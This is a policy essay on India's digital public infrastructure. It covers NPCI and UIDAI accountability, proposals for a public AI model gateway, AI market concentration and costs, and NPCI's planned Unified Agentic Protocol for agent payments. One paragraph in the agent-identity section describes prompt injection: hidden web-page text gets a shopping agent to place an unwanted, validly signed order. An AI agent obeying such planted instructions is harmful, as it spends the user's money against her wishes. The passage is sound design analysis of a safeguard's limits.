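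The India Forum's *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?* (2026) calls the decision poorly reasoned. The national auditor chooses NPCI's auditor, as it does for government companies, and the finance minister told Parliament during the debate on the payments law that NPCI would be a public sector corporation. The essay also argues that NPCI depends on public money, since the government allocated 87.3 billion rupees between 2021 and 2025 to support low-value UPI payments and RuPay debit cards. This argument is weaker, because the money was also meant for banks and other payment firms. The argument about control is strong, because it is odd to treat a company as private when state-owned banks own most of it and ministers announce what it may charge.

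NPCI has also told the Madras High Court that it isn't part of the state for constitutional purposes, so there is reason to worry that a company running an AI gateway might use the same defence.

A finance ministry committee recommended in 2016 that NPCI broaden its ownership and separate its infrastructure from its rule-making. Rajkotwala and Jadhav note that the recommendation was not binding, so NPCI still runs the switch and writes the rules.

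Making an operator a statutory body doesn't separate those jobs either. UIDAI writes the regulations for Aadhaar, runs the database, appoints the organisations that enrol people and is supposed to inspect those that use its identity checks. But Parliament has set out UIDAI's powers in a statute, and the national auditor can examine how the agency uses them.

### What the auditor found

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national auditor, did so in *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), which covers 2014 to 2019. The report reached Parliament in April 2022, according to the press release *Audit Report on ‘Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India’ Presented* (2022).

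It found gaps in all four kinds of state capacity. The specification was incomplete. Only people who have lived in India for at least 182 of the previous 365 days can normally enrol, but UIDAI never said what proof it required and accepted the applicant's word. Supervision was weak. UIDAI appointed organisations to run identity checks without verifying their equipment and couldn't confirm that they followed its security rules. It also didn't fine its main technology contractor when the biometric systems missed their targets.

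UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019. That is only about one in 2,600 of the numbers issued, but it counts just the duplicates UIDAI had found. More worryingly, UIDAI had no system for analysing why identity checks failed. Even if the accuracy figure it gave the Supreme Court was right, UIDAI couldn't tell whether the remaining failures came from worn fingerprints, bad scanners or poor enrolment records, each of which needs a different remedy.

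People often paid to correct the errors. More than 73% of the 30.4 million biometric updates in 2018–19 were voluntary ones for which residents paid a fee. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India saw this as a sign that the original records were poor, and suggested that UIDAI reconsider charging people for faults that weren't theirs.

Complaints made at regional offices didn't get the attention of headquarters, so nobody had a complete picture of what was going wrong. UIDAI also withheld or delayed some records the auditors had asked for, including files on security, complaints and its partners' own audits.

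UIDAI did some things well. It enrolled more than a billion people in a decade, fined enrolment partners for poor work, and accepted the auditor's recommendations in October 2020. But nobody has done an equally detailed public audit of how NPCI runs UPI.

### Who writes the specifications

Much of the design work on India's systems has come from outside government. One important group is iSPIRT, a think tank that software entrepreneurs launched in 2013 and volunteers sustain. The American aid agency USAID credited iSPIRT with starting India Stack, the collective name for the identity, payment and data systems. iSPIRT has also promoted the Open Credit Enablement Network, a set of shared rules for lending.

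Usha Ramanathan, a legal researcher and critic of Aadhaar, objects that people who set Aadhaar's framework while inside government later built products that made money from it. The group's reputation suffered further in 2017, when its co-founder Sharad Sharma admitted to trolling Aadhaar's critics from anonymous accounts and apologised.

Defenders of this arrangement reply that the government needed engineers it couldn't hire, and that volunteers gave it their skills for free. They add that any company can build on a published specification, so the people who write it gain no exclusive right. These arguments have some merit, but the people who draft a specification know it months before their competitors and can choose which problems it solves. The second argument also holds only while the specification stays public, and UPI's is no longer public.

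The next generation of systems is taking shape in much the same way. NITI Aayog's *DPI@2047 for Viksit Bharat* (2026), a roadmap from the government's policy think tank, lists five lead contributors, two from the EkStep Foundation and three from the consultancy Deloitte. Nilekani, who co-founded EkStep, and EkStep's chief executive hold two of the three seats on the expert council. The roadmap recommends making AI available to everyone through DPI and setting up district programmes that would give technology firms "a secure pipeline of work".

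This is not evidence of wrongdoing, and the document names its contributors. But a ministry that relies on outsiders to draft an AI specification needs enough engineers of its own to tell when a clause favours somebody. It could also publish each draft for comment, ask drafters to declare their investments, and keep them off the panel that chooses suppliers.

### No definition in law

No Indian statute defines DPI, so calling a system DPI brings no legal duties. The chief executive of Digi Yatra, which runs the airport face-recognition system, said in 2025 that it wanted "DPI status" to help it expand into hotels, offices and examinations. Rajkotwala and Jadhav point out that it isn't clear who could grant that status or what it would require.

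Digi Yatra also shows the damage an unclear contract can do. The non-profit foundation that runs it is in a dispute at the Delhi High Court with its former supplier, Data Evolve, over who owns the software rights. The outcome may affect the data of more than 100 million people, and the foundation should have settled ownership before the first passenger used the system.

A law could deal with this without a perfect definition of DPI. It could apply to any system that a public body funds or endorses and that more than, say, 50 million people use. The operator would have to publish its specifications, commission an independent assessment before launch, and answer information requests. But a broad law might burden systems that already have a good regulator, so Parliament would have to decide how it fits with laws such as the one on payments.

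### What other countries have copied

India had signed agreements on DPI with 24 countries by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. These countries include Jamaica and Kenya, where courts had earlier stopped domestic identity schemes. UPI works in eight other countries, and more than 25 countries are adopting or considering MOSIP, an open-source identity platform developed in India.

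These figures count agreements and launches, so they are weak evidence of whether services have improved. UPI's presence abroad is also more limited than it sounds. In France, for example, it mainly lets visitors from India pay in some shops, while French customers use their own payment systems.

The Philippines built its national identity system on MOSIP, but software couldn't do the whole job. The country enrolled people much faster than it could print their cards, and in 2022 it began issuing paper versions. Andhra Pradesh's success also depended on things software couldn't provide, such as a state willing to replace failing banks and local women who could pay people in cash.

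### What AI would add

An AI layer would need all of this and more, because a good answer is much harder to specify than a valid payment. NPCI can test whether a bank takes 400 rupees from one account and adds 400 to another, but no list of test questions can cover everything a farmer might ask a model.

A tester can still estimate how often a model fails. If it answers n randomly chosen questions without a serious error, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly:

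3 / n

Suppose a public gateway offers 20 models to farmers and wants to show that each gives dangerous pesticide advice less than once in 10,000 answers. It needs 30,000 clean answers from each model. If the companies update their models every month, that comes to 7.2 million answers a year:

20 × 12 × 30,000 = 7,200,000

An agronomist who checks 200 answers a day can check 50,000 in 250 days, so the gateway would need 144 agronomists for one language. Software could do most of the grading, but experts would still have to check its grades. The gateway could also offer fewer models or test minor updates less thoroughly.

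The rules would also have to change quickly. NPCI can write technical rules fast. It limited banks' status queries within weeks of the April 2025 outage. It has been much slower with rules that hurt powerful companies, and its cap on market share is still not in force six years after NPCI announced it. If testing takes three months and models change every month, an approved model will be three versions old when farmers first use it. The gateway could instead admit new versions immediately for low-risk tasks, such as summarising a leaflet, and bar them from giving medical or legal advice until they pass the tests.

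Disputes about agents would be harder still. If Asha's payment to Ravi goes missing, the banks' records show where it stopped. But if she tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked with rice, and it buys 25 kilograms because the price is about to rise, the records will show that the agent placed the order and that the shop delivered it. They won't show whether she authorised such a large purchase, or whether she, the app maker, the model company or the shop should pay for the mistake. By the time someone hears the case, the model company may have retired the model, so nobody can rerun it. An adjudicator would need a record of the agent's instructions and actions, but protecting privacy means storing as little as possible. Automatic refunds for small sums would keep most cases away from adjudicators, though some false claims would be paid.

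India has budgeted very little for this kind of work. In March 2024, the cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Computing got 44% of that, while safe and trusted AI got about 205 million rupees, or 0.2%. That is 41 million a year, less than half the 86 million that the 144 agronomists alone would cost at a hypothetical annual salary of 600,000 rupees. UIDAI spent 8.9 billion rupees in 2020–21, more than 200 times the yearly safety budget. The government's AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, is a hub that shares research among universities and other partners, so it isn't set up to approve models every month or hear complaints.

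The comparison is a little unfair, since the mission's safety money was for research and tools, not for running a gateway. A gateway could also charge model companies for testing. Staff may be harder to find than money. UIDAI had filled only 243 of its 349 posts by March 2021, twelve years after the government created it, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, and most of its officers were on loan from other departments.

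## Would a common gateway to AI models reduce concentration?

An AI gateway needs staff and testing, which would be easier to justify if the gateway reduced a few companies' control over AI. Whether it could do so depends on what it connects, and India's three main proposals differ on this.

### The Indian proposals

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, described the government's plan in two quite different ways on consecutive days. On 17 February 2026 he promised a range of secure, tested AI tools that people could use and build on for free, according to Business Today's *AI Mission 2.0 To Launch 'AI Like UPI' Model* (2026). The next day he spoke of a common structure for many models, as Deccan Chronicle reported. The first plan is a catalogue of finished products that the government chooses, such as a crop adviser, while the common structure would let developers choose among models themselves.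 Neither report names an operator or a launch date.

The Unified AI Interface would let agents deal with each other directly, so it is closer to ONDC than to UPI. *India moves toward a "UPI for AI"*, a rather promotional trade article in The Mainstream, reports that Avataar, the company behind the interface, presented the architecture to the prime minister and aimed to have solutions ready for the February summit. The project's website, run by Avataar, describes it as part of the government's IndiaAI Mission and sets out a five-step protocol. Neither source reports any live traffic.

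The Unified Intelligence Interface has the most detailed argument behind it but the least official standing, since it comes from an article in The Hindu of 31 July 2026. The article argues that India should make AI cheap to run instead of competing to train the best models. According to Civilsdaily's summary, the plan combines a common gateway with cheap computing and would require anyone who builds a model with subsidised computing or public data to release its weights openly. Verified start-ups and students would get free tokens, and growing businesses would pay.

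### One request through the gateway

The article lists what the gateway should do but doesn't explain how it would work. The steps below take those details from OpenRouter, an American company that sells access to hundreds of models through a single address. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenRouter works. Suppose the contract-summary firm in Pune uses a public version of this service.

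1. **Identity.** The firm's software sends a request with its key. The gateway looks up the key in its registry and checks that the firm has credit left.
2. **Consent.** The contract belongs to the firm's customer, so the request includes a record that the customer agreed to share it for this purpose.
3. **Choice of model.** The firm names a model or sets a rule, such as the cheapest one that has passed the gateway's legal test and runs on servers in India.
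4. **Forwarding.** The gateway converts the request into the format that the model's host expects. If the host doesn't answer, the gateway tries the firm's second choice.
5. **Metering.** The host returns the summary and a token count.
6. **Billing.** At the earlier hypothetical prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens, the host charges 5.1 cents. A 5.5% fee, which is what OpenRouter charges on prepaid credit, adds 0.3 cents.
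7. **Log.** The gateway records the time, the firm, the model version, the token counts and the price. It has no need to keep the contract.

Deciding which host serves each request gives the gateway's operator a lot of power. Some open-weight models have more than 20 hosts. If most firms ask for the cheapest, a host that charges slightly less than the others gets nearly all the traffic until its servers are full. A rule that favoured speed would send the traffic to a different host. A public gateway would therefore have to publish its routing rule, and companies would lobby over the wording.

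AI usage is hard to meter. Models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a lower price per token can still mean a higher bill. Some models also charge for "reasoning" tokens, the intermediate work they do before answering, which the customer often can't see and the gateway can't count. NPCI doesn't have this problem because every bank measures payments in rupees.

### Private versions of the same thing

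Developers can already get much of what a common gateway would offer without the government. Many model companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular, so trying a rival's model often takes only a new address, key and model name. On OpenRouter, a developer only has to change one piece of text in the request, as Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) explain in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

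Another shared standard, Anthropic's 2024 Model Context Protocol, connects models to outside tools and data. The Pune firm could use it to let a model search its document store. It complements a gateway because it governs what a model can reach, not which model is used. In *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) say the protocol makes tools easier to connect, but think its success depends on common rules for authentication, usage limits and audits.

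OpenRouter's growth suggests that connecting to models isn't difficult, at least for developers, although the case for a public gateway assumed it was. A firm that spends $10,000 a year through OpenRouter would save about $550 by using a public gateway that charged no fee, which is unlikely to change which model it buys.

A public gateway could still be useful for more than connecting users to models. It could bill in rupees, distribute subsidised tokens, admit small Indian models that a foreign company has no reason to list, and give members a right to a hearing before it removes them. Private routing also carries some risk that one company will come to control it. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues knew of no other router with substantial business use.

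### Where the market is concentrated

AI companies depend on one another in a chain, and a gateway would sit near the end of it.

| Part of the market | Recent figures | What a gateway could change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power | Almost nothing |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google take about 62% of spending | A little, by sending work to smaller hosts |
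| Training | Ten companies sell closed models on OpenRouter, and 75 offer open-weight ones | Little, because training costs stay the same |
| Model access | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 88% of business spending on models | The most |
| Consumer assistants | In one survey, 67% of people used ChatGPT and 48% Gemini | Little, because people open an app directly |

The chip figure is an estimate from early 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group. Synergy Research Group's cloud figures are for the third quarter of 2025, and Demirer and colleagues' count of model makers is from December 2025. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic, estimated business spending at the end of 2025. The survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), had 237 respondents. About a quarter used DeepSeek, so the respondents were probably keener on AI than most people.

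Menlo's figures give Anthropic 40% of business spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Their contribution to the HHI is:

40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

That is well above the American threshold of 1,800 but below the 3,050 for UPI's two leading apps. The market that an AI gateway is supposed to open up was therefore already less concentrated than the market for apps on UPI, the network that inspired the gateway.

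The answer also depends on how broadly the market is defined. On OpenRouter in 2025, programming, health and marketing each had an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation was close to 8,000. The HHI across all uses was much lower because different companies led in different fields.

A gateway could increase competition most among companies that host open-weight models. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025. The makers of closed models decide who may host them, and authorised hosts charge nearly identical prices, so another route to the same model wouldn't make it cheaper.

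Even among open-weight models, usage is concentrated in a few families. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the top three families received 70% of requests in a sample of frequently used models, for a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 2,020. Customers had many other models to choose from, so a lack of access can't explain this concentration.

### How readily developers switch

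Demirer and colleagues used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service to study how many AI models firms use. The share of firms using more than one in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model, so they seem to have been trying out the others. Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models at the time, and some of these firms were only choosing between two products from the same company.

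The most popular models on OpenRouter change quickly. None of the top ten in December 2025 existed in February of that year. Zhang and colleagues tracked individual versions for longer and found that a top version loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies take about four fifths of the share it loses.

Most of this drop in share comes from growth in the market. OpenRouter's revenue rises about twelvefold over a typical top version's first year. If a version starts with $100 of a $1,000 market and earns $92 of a $12,000 market a year later, its share falls from 10% to 0.8%, though its revenue falls only 8%. Zhang and colleagues found the same 8% fall in revenue for the median top version still on sale after a year. Rivals mostly won new business, though some old customers must have left too.

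Other evidence suggests that new models don't usually take customers from rivals. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports this as a general pattern. The two findings are mostly consistent because they cover different periods. Demirer and colleagues looked at the 20 days on either side of a launch, when a company's own customers upgrade. Over a year, rivals release better models and win much of the new demand.

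How quickly a top version loses share also varies a lot by use. Its share halves in about nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, but doesn't fall at all in translation.

OpenRouter is the closest thing we have to a test of a common gateway, and the result is mixed. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025, which is a sign of competition. But the leader usually had between a quarter and half of all traffic, and overall concentration stayed fairly stable. Easy switching therefore seems to change who leads much more than how far ahead the leaders are. OpenRouter also attracts developers who want to be able to switch, while Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to move more slowly because they have to test a new model with the rest of their systems.

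### What keeps customers where they are

Changing the model name in a request takes seconds, but checking the new model's results takes much longer. The Pune firm has spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model. Before it can trust another, it has to run a few hundred old contracts through the new model and have a lawyer read the summaries.

A firm may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. If the model is closed, the tuned version stays on the maker's servers. The firm can take its examples to a competitor, but it would have to pay for the training again and might get worse results.

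Discounts also discourage customers from switching models. Model companies charge much less for text they have recently processed, such as instructions sent with every request. Suppose the firm's instructions are 10,000 tokens long and the discount is 90%. At $2 per million tokens, they cost 2 cents the first time and 0.2 cents after that. If the gateway sends each request to a different model, the firm pays 2 cents every time.

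Consumers face different obstacles. Of the 170 active users who gave full answers to the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey, 82.4% already used at least two assistants. But an assistant that has stored two years of someone's questions has an advantage over one they have just started using, and a gateway for developers would not remove it. A standard way to transfer that history, with the user's consent, might do more for competition. Account Aggregators already do something similar for bank statements.

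Defaults also affect concentration. Google can put Gemini on Android phones, and Microsoft can put Copilot in Word. People who get an assistant this way never see a list of models, so the number of models in a public registry makes no difference to them.

### Why an answer is not like a payment

A 10-rupee payment takes UPI's switch about as much work as one for 10,000 rupees, but the cost of AI requests varies widely. At 20 cents per million tokens and 90 rupees to the dollar, translating a short message of 100 tokens costs about 0.2 paise. The Pune contract costs about 4.6 rupees, or 2,500 times as much, and an agent that works for an hour can cost far more. The state can therefore offer free access to a payment switch at a small, predictable cost, but free access to models would commit it to open-ended spending.

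Nagar and Eaves, in *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure*, call this cost a chief concern for any government that wants to add AI to its national systems. An example shows why. Suppose India gives 100 million people 10,000 tokens a day each, which covers about 7,000 English words of questions and answers:

100 million × 10,000 = 1 trillion tokens a day

That would be only about 4% of OpenRouter's traffic in October 2026. Buyers there paid about $1 per million input tokens and $2–4 per million output tokens in 2025, on average. The average has stayed roughly level because people keep moving to better models. If 80% of the tokens are input and output costs $3, the blended price is:

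0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $3 = $1.40 per million tokens

A trillion tokens a day would then cost $1.4 million a day, or $511 million (about 46 billion rupees) a year. The IndiaAI Mission's whole budget, including chips, models and training courses, averages 20.7 billion rupees a year.

| Model used | Price per million tokens | Cost per year (rupees) | Share of the mission's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
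| Small | $0.20 | 6.6 billion | 32% |
| Average | $1.40 | 46 billion | 222% |
| Expensive | $3.60 | 118 billion | 570% |
| Small for 90% of tokens, expensive for the rest | $0.54 | 17.7 billion | 86% |

The small model's price is close to what OpenRouter's translation users paid for input, and the expensive model's prices are the hypothetical ones from the Pune example. People who write in Indian languages would often run out sooner, because many models split those scripts into more tokens than English.

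Vaishnaw believes that smaller, focused models can handle more than 90% of uses, BestMediaInfo reported. If he is right, the last row applies and the scheme looks just about affordable. But the expensive tenth of the tokens would cost twice as much as the rest combined, so the bill depends mainly on how strictly the gateway limits access to the best models. Nagar and Eaves also advise governments to work out which tasks small models can do.

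Falling prices help. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of quality drops by about 70% a year. At that rate, today's cost of 46 billion rupees would fall to 14 billion after one year and about 4 billion after two. But costs would fall this much only if people were content with today's quality, and OpenRouter's customers have spent the savings on better models.

### The chips India has already subsidised

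By February 2026, the government had arranged under the IndiaAI Mission for private companies to offer start-ups, researchers and public bodies more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at 65 rupees an hour. Vaishnaw announced another 20,000 that month, according to PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026).

Those chips could probably handle the free tokens in the example. A trillion tokens a day is about 300 per second for each of the 38,000 GPUs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that each of its eight-GPU servers produced about 14,800 output tokens a second, or 1,850 per GPU, running one of the best open-weight models of the time. Even with generous room for busy hours, India would need only some of its GPUs for the free tokens, but the government meant many of them for training.

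It isn't clear how much of the 38,000-GPU fleet researchers and start-ups use. The government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full fleet, running around the clock, would use up those hours in about ten days. But the approved total may leave out the large model-building projects, so it doesn't show that the chips sit idle. By October, 14 companies had won bids to supply GPUs under the mission, and they were likely to offer capacity to global firms, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

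Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, thinks the government is subsidising GPUs, the one input that would have become cheap anyway. He would spend more on data, especially in Indian languages. He has a good point about price, but his argument is less convincing on timing, because a start-up that needs 500 GPUs this year can't wait for them to become cheap in 2029.

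### Who would join, and who would gain

A gateway needs models that people want. India's banks had good reason to join UPI, since they operate under the Reserve Bank and their customers expected it. An American model company is under no such pressure. It could stay out, as big retailers can with ONDC, or offer only older models through the gateway and keep its best ones for customers who buy from it directly.

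OpenRouter offers nearly every model that developers can buy, including closed ones, although no law requires model companies to take part. These companies seem willing to sell through an intermediary that brings them customers and lets them set their own prices. They would be much more likely to refuse a public gateway that capped prices, required months of testing or gave officials access to prompts. The government therefore faces a trade-off between imposing more rules and offering more models.

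A common format could also slow the adoption of new features. It would have to cover the features that all models share, but companies compete by adding new ones, such as better voice conversations or control over how long a model reasons. If the format takes a year to include a feature, developers of the best applications will bypass the gateway. The operator could let developers pass extra instructions straight to one model, but a developer who relies on them is tied to that model again.

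*DPI-AI Framework* (2026), by the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore and the Center for Digital Public Infrastructure, suggests a narrower design that might avoid this. It would make each task a separate block that public systems can call and auditors can check. A block that translates Tamil into Hindi takes a Tamil sentence and returns a Hindi one, whichever model it uses, so the agency could replace the model without changing anything else. A lasting standard is much easier to write for one task than for everything a model can do.

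If models became cheap and interchangeable, the companies with the most users would be the first to benefit from the savings, because they buy the most tokens. After UPI made banks interchangeable for payments, two apps ended up with most of the customers. The company behind a popular assistant could use a public gateway to cut its costs without sharing the memories the assistant has stored about its users.

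The case for a gateway looks better for open-weight models, but most OpenRouter customers didn't switch to them even though switching takes seconds. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Open-weight models also cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, an estimate that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat in the 2026 journal version of the study. Yet the open-weight share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% that December.

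Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. Closed models may be better in ways that tests don't measure, or customers may worry about the privacy, support and reputation of the alternatives. A gateway can't do much about the first, but it could help with the second. Hosts of the same open-weight model can differ more than fivefold in speed, and some may save money by running it with less precise numbers, which can make its answers worse. A small Indian host has no easy way to prove that its service is good. If a public body tested every host and published the results, customers could have independent evidence of the quality of hosts they don't know.

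A public gateway would probably help small hosts and application makers but leave the leading model companies about as far ahead as they are now. It might lower prices more than it reduces concentration, and lower prices could still help start-ups with little money.

### When Washington withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The government says its official framework for early access to new models is voluntary and requires no licence. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by the American legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

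No Indian gateway could have kept those models running. Requests would have failed even with a valid registry entry, a working address and a customer with credit. The models were unavailable for 19 days, compared with five hours for UPI's worst recent outage. Even if nothing else went wrong all year, their availability for 2026 would be about 94.8%.

With a gateway, the Pune firm could have coped with the interruption more easily by listing a second model in advance, and its requests would have gone there within seconds. This works when one company's models become unavailable. If the US government restricted all the leading American companies at once, the backup would have to come from outside that group.

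Open-weight models offer the best protection, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Many of the best are Chinese, which may worry Indian officials for other reasons, but a copy on an Indian server keeps working whatever the Chinese government decides. Chips are a weaker point because India imports them, and Civilsdaily notes that the plan to reach 100,000 GPUs depends on other countries' export decisions. An embargo would stop India from adding GPUs, though the ones it already has would keep working.

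### Two other remedies

The European Union has mostly tried to open up the big companies' systems instead of building a shared one. Its Digital Markets Act, which made WhatsApp accept messages from other apps, also covers phone operating systems. In January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI assistants use the same Android features as Gemini. Those proceedings address defaults, which a gateway can't change. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for the move.

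These rules don't require taxpayers to pay for tokens. But they work only if the regulator can enforce them against companies with very good lawyers. They can also take years to have an effect, as with WhatsApp, and an AI company could release a dozen models in that time.

The other remedy is to pay for the models themselves. Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment* points to C-DOT, a government-funded centre that designed a telephone switch for harsh rural conditions. C-DOT passed the technology to several Indian manufacturers, whose competition brought down prices. The IndiaAI Mission is trying something similar with 20 home-grown models: 12 large models that handle more than text and eight small language models.

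A telephone switch stays useful for many years, but research on OpenRouter suggests that a new coding model loses half its market share within about two months. A government that paid for a coding model would soon have to pay for another or lose its users. Translation is a much better target because the top models keep their share and it was the most concentrated use on OpenRouter. A good public translation model would therefore stay useful for longer and could do more to reduce concentration.

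The proposed open-weights condition would let any company host a publicly supported model, but it might also discourage firms from accepting the support. A firm that expects large profits from its model will prefer to pay for its own chips. That seems acceptable for uses such as translation between Tamil and Hindi, where few companies expect large profits. Datasets last even longer than models. Thousands of hours of recorded Bhojpuri speech would remain useful even as the market leader changed.

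## How AI agents would be registered, authorised and cut off

When a gateway forwards a contract to an AI model, it only has to identify which firm to bill. A shop has a harder problem when an AI agent places an order. Suppose Asha has told an agent to keep her kitchen stocked with rice and cooking oil, and a 700-rupee order for them reaches the shop's computer. It may well be from Asha's agent, but it could also be from a thief, or from an agent she got rid of last week.

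### The parts of an agent's identity

Engineers would solve this with digital credentials, much like those that already protect websites and company networks.

1. **A key.** The agent has a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the agent signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.
2. **A link to a person or firm.** A key alone doesn't identify anyone. An issuer, such as a bank, therefore signs a statement that this key belongs to an agent that a named company runs for one of the bank's customers.
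3. **A limited grant of authority.** Asha signs a permission that lets the agent spend up to 750 rupees a week on groceries, at this shop only, for the next 90 days.
4. **Proof at the point of use.** The shop sends the agent a random number, and the agent signs it together with the order. The number is new each time, so a thief who has recorded an old order can't send it again.
5. **A record.** The shop, the bank and the agent's maker each keep their part of the signed exchange in case of a dispute.
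6. **Withdrawal.** If Asha changes her mind or someone steals the key, the issuer adds the credential to a list of cancelled ones, which the shop has to check. The issuer can also make credentials that expire quickly and stop renewing them.

The agent should have its own credentials. If Asha gives it her password, the shop can't tell the two of them apart, and she can't cut off the agent without changing the password. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Chan and colleagues propose separate credentials for the user, the agent and the permission that connects them.

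The OpenID Foundation maintains a standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Its paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) finds that existing standards work well for agents inside a single company's systems, but much less well when agents cross between companies or pass work to other agents. If Asha's agent asks a second agent to compare prices, the second should be able to read the shop's catalogue but not spend her money.

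An agent with these credentials can still be tricked into following a stranger's instructions hidden in the text of a web page, an attack called prompt injection. If the hidden text gets Asha's agent to order 700 rupees' worth of ghee, the order will pass every check, because the agent will have signed it with a valid key and stayed within its budget.

### NPCI's Unified Agentic Protocol

NPCI has been developing most of these parts for UPI as the Unified Agentic Protocol, or UAP (some reports call it the Unified Agent Protocol). UPI currently checks a person and her phone. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), under the new protocol the network would also establish whether her agent is legitimate, whether it may act for her, how far its authority goes and who is accountable if it exceeds that authority. The underlying payment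 system would stay as it is.

The agents could come from shopping apps, payment apps, dedicated agent companies or general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*. A shared registry would save banks, shops and agent companies from vetting each other one by one. It might later extend to payment cards and bills, according to 商傳媒's *印度為UPI支付引進AI代理註冊 強化金融科技監管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

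NPCI would confirm that a payment request was genuine without seeing what the agent bought. But it would keep logs of agents' transactions, according to Vision IAS's *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol* (2026). As with Aadhaar checks, a name alone can reveal a lot. If one of Asha's agents only orders medicine, NPCI can tell roughly what she bought.

The protocol would build on two tools that UPI already has. The first is UPI Circle, which lets one person pay from another's account. It launched in August 2024, according to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024). NPCI extended it to devices and software in October 2025, and Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025) sets out the rules. Asha would link the agent in her UPI app and confirm with two-factor authentication. The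 agent's sponsoring bank must assess the software's security before admitting it, and Asha's bank must check the agent's identifiers on every payment.

The spending limits are fairly tight. An agent can spend up to 5,000 rupees at a time and 15,000 a month, but no more than 5,000 in total in the first 24 hours. It can pay only merchants in India. But Asha can link up to five devices or agents, which together could spend 75,000 rupees a month.

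The other tool, Reserve Pay, lets a customer set aside money with a merchant and then make several payments from it, according to NPCI's *Brand Guideline RESERVE PAY*. She enters her PIN once, and the merchant can then collect each payment without asking her again, according to Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay*. Many banks limit the reserve to 10,000 rupees for up to 90 days, according to PaymentsJournal's *India's UPI Could Add Agentic Payments for Everyday Transactions*. Apetrei reports that these limits could change for agents, and that NPCI also wants to let customers set rules for when and how much an agent may pay.

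NPCI planned to launch the protocol at a fintech conference in Mumbai on 10 September 2026. Late the evening before, it told the industry that the launch would not go ahead because the Reserve Bank hadn't cleared the protocol. Five people aware of the matter told Business Standard that the unresolved concerns included user protection, liability when an agent goes rogue, and standards for governing the new technology. NPCI expected to work on these for a few months and then ask for approval again. One of the five said that India's payment rules had been "designed keeping human users in mind" and that the industry needed enforceable guidelines for agents.

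The hold hasn't stopped private companies. In June 2026 the payments company Pine Labs launched its own protocol, P3P. A customer authorises an agent once, and the agent then chooses and pays by itself. The first service to use P3P, Gullak, lets people have an agent buy gold when the price reaches a target, according to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). Reuters' *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments* describes a pilot that NPCI itself had begun with the payments firm Razorpay in October 2025, which let people shop at the online grocer Bigbasket through ChatGPT. If the national protocol takes much longer, shops may build their systems around private ones first.

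### Ten thousand rupees and too much cooking oil

Suppose Asha reserves 10,000 rupees with an online grocer for 90 days and links her agent through UPI Circle. Ninety days is about 13 weeks, so she tells the agent to spend no more than 750 rupees a week. In the second week the agent finds a discount on cooking oil and orders 4,000 rupees' worth.

The payment is below the 5,000-rupee limit and well within the reserve, so her bank pays. Her weekly budget exists only as a sentence in her conversation with the agent. The bank could enforce it only if the agent's maker had turned it into a rule the bank's computers could read.

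NPCI hasn't published its planned liability framework, so the last column of this table is a guess from the existing rules.

| What happens | Who could refuse | Who could trace it | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
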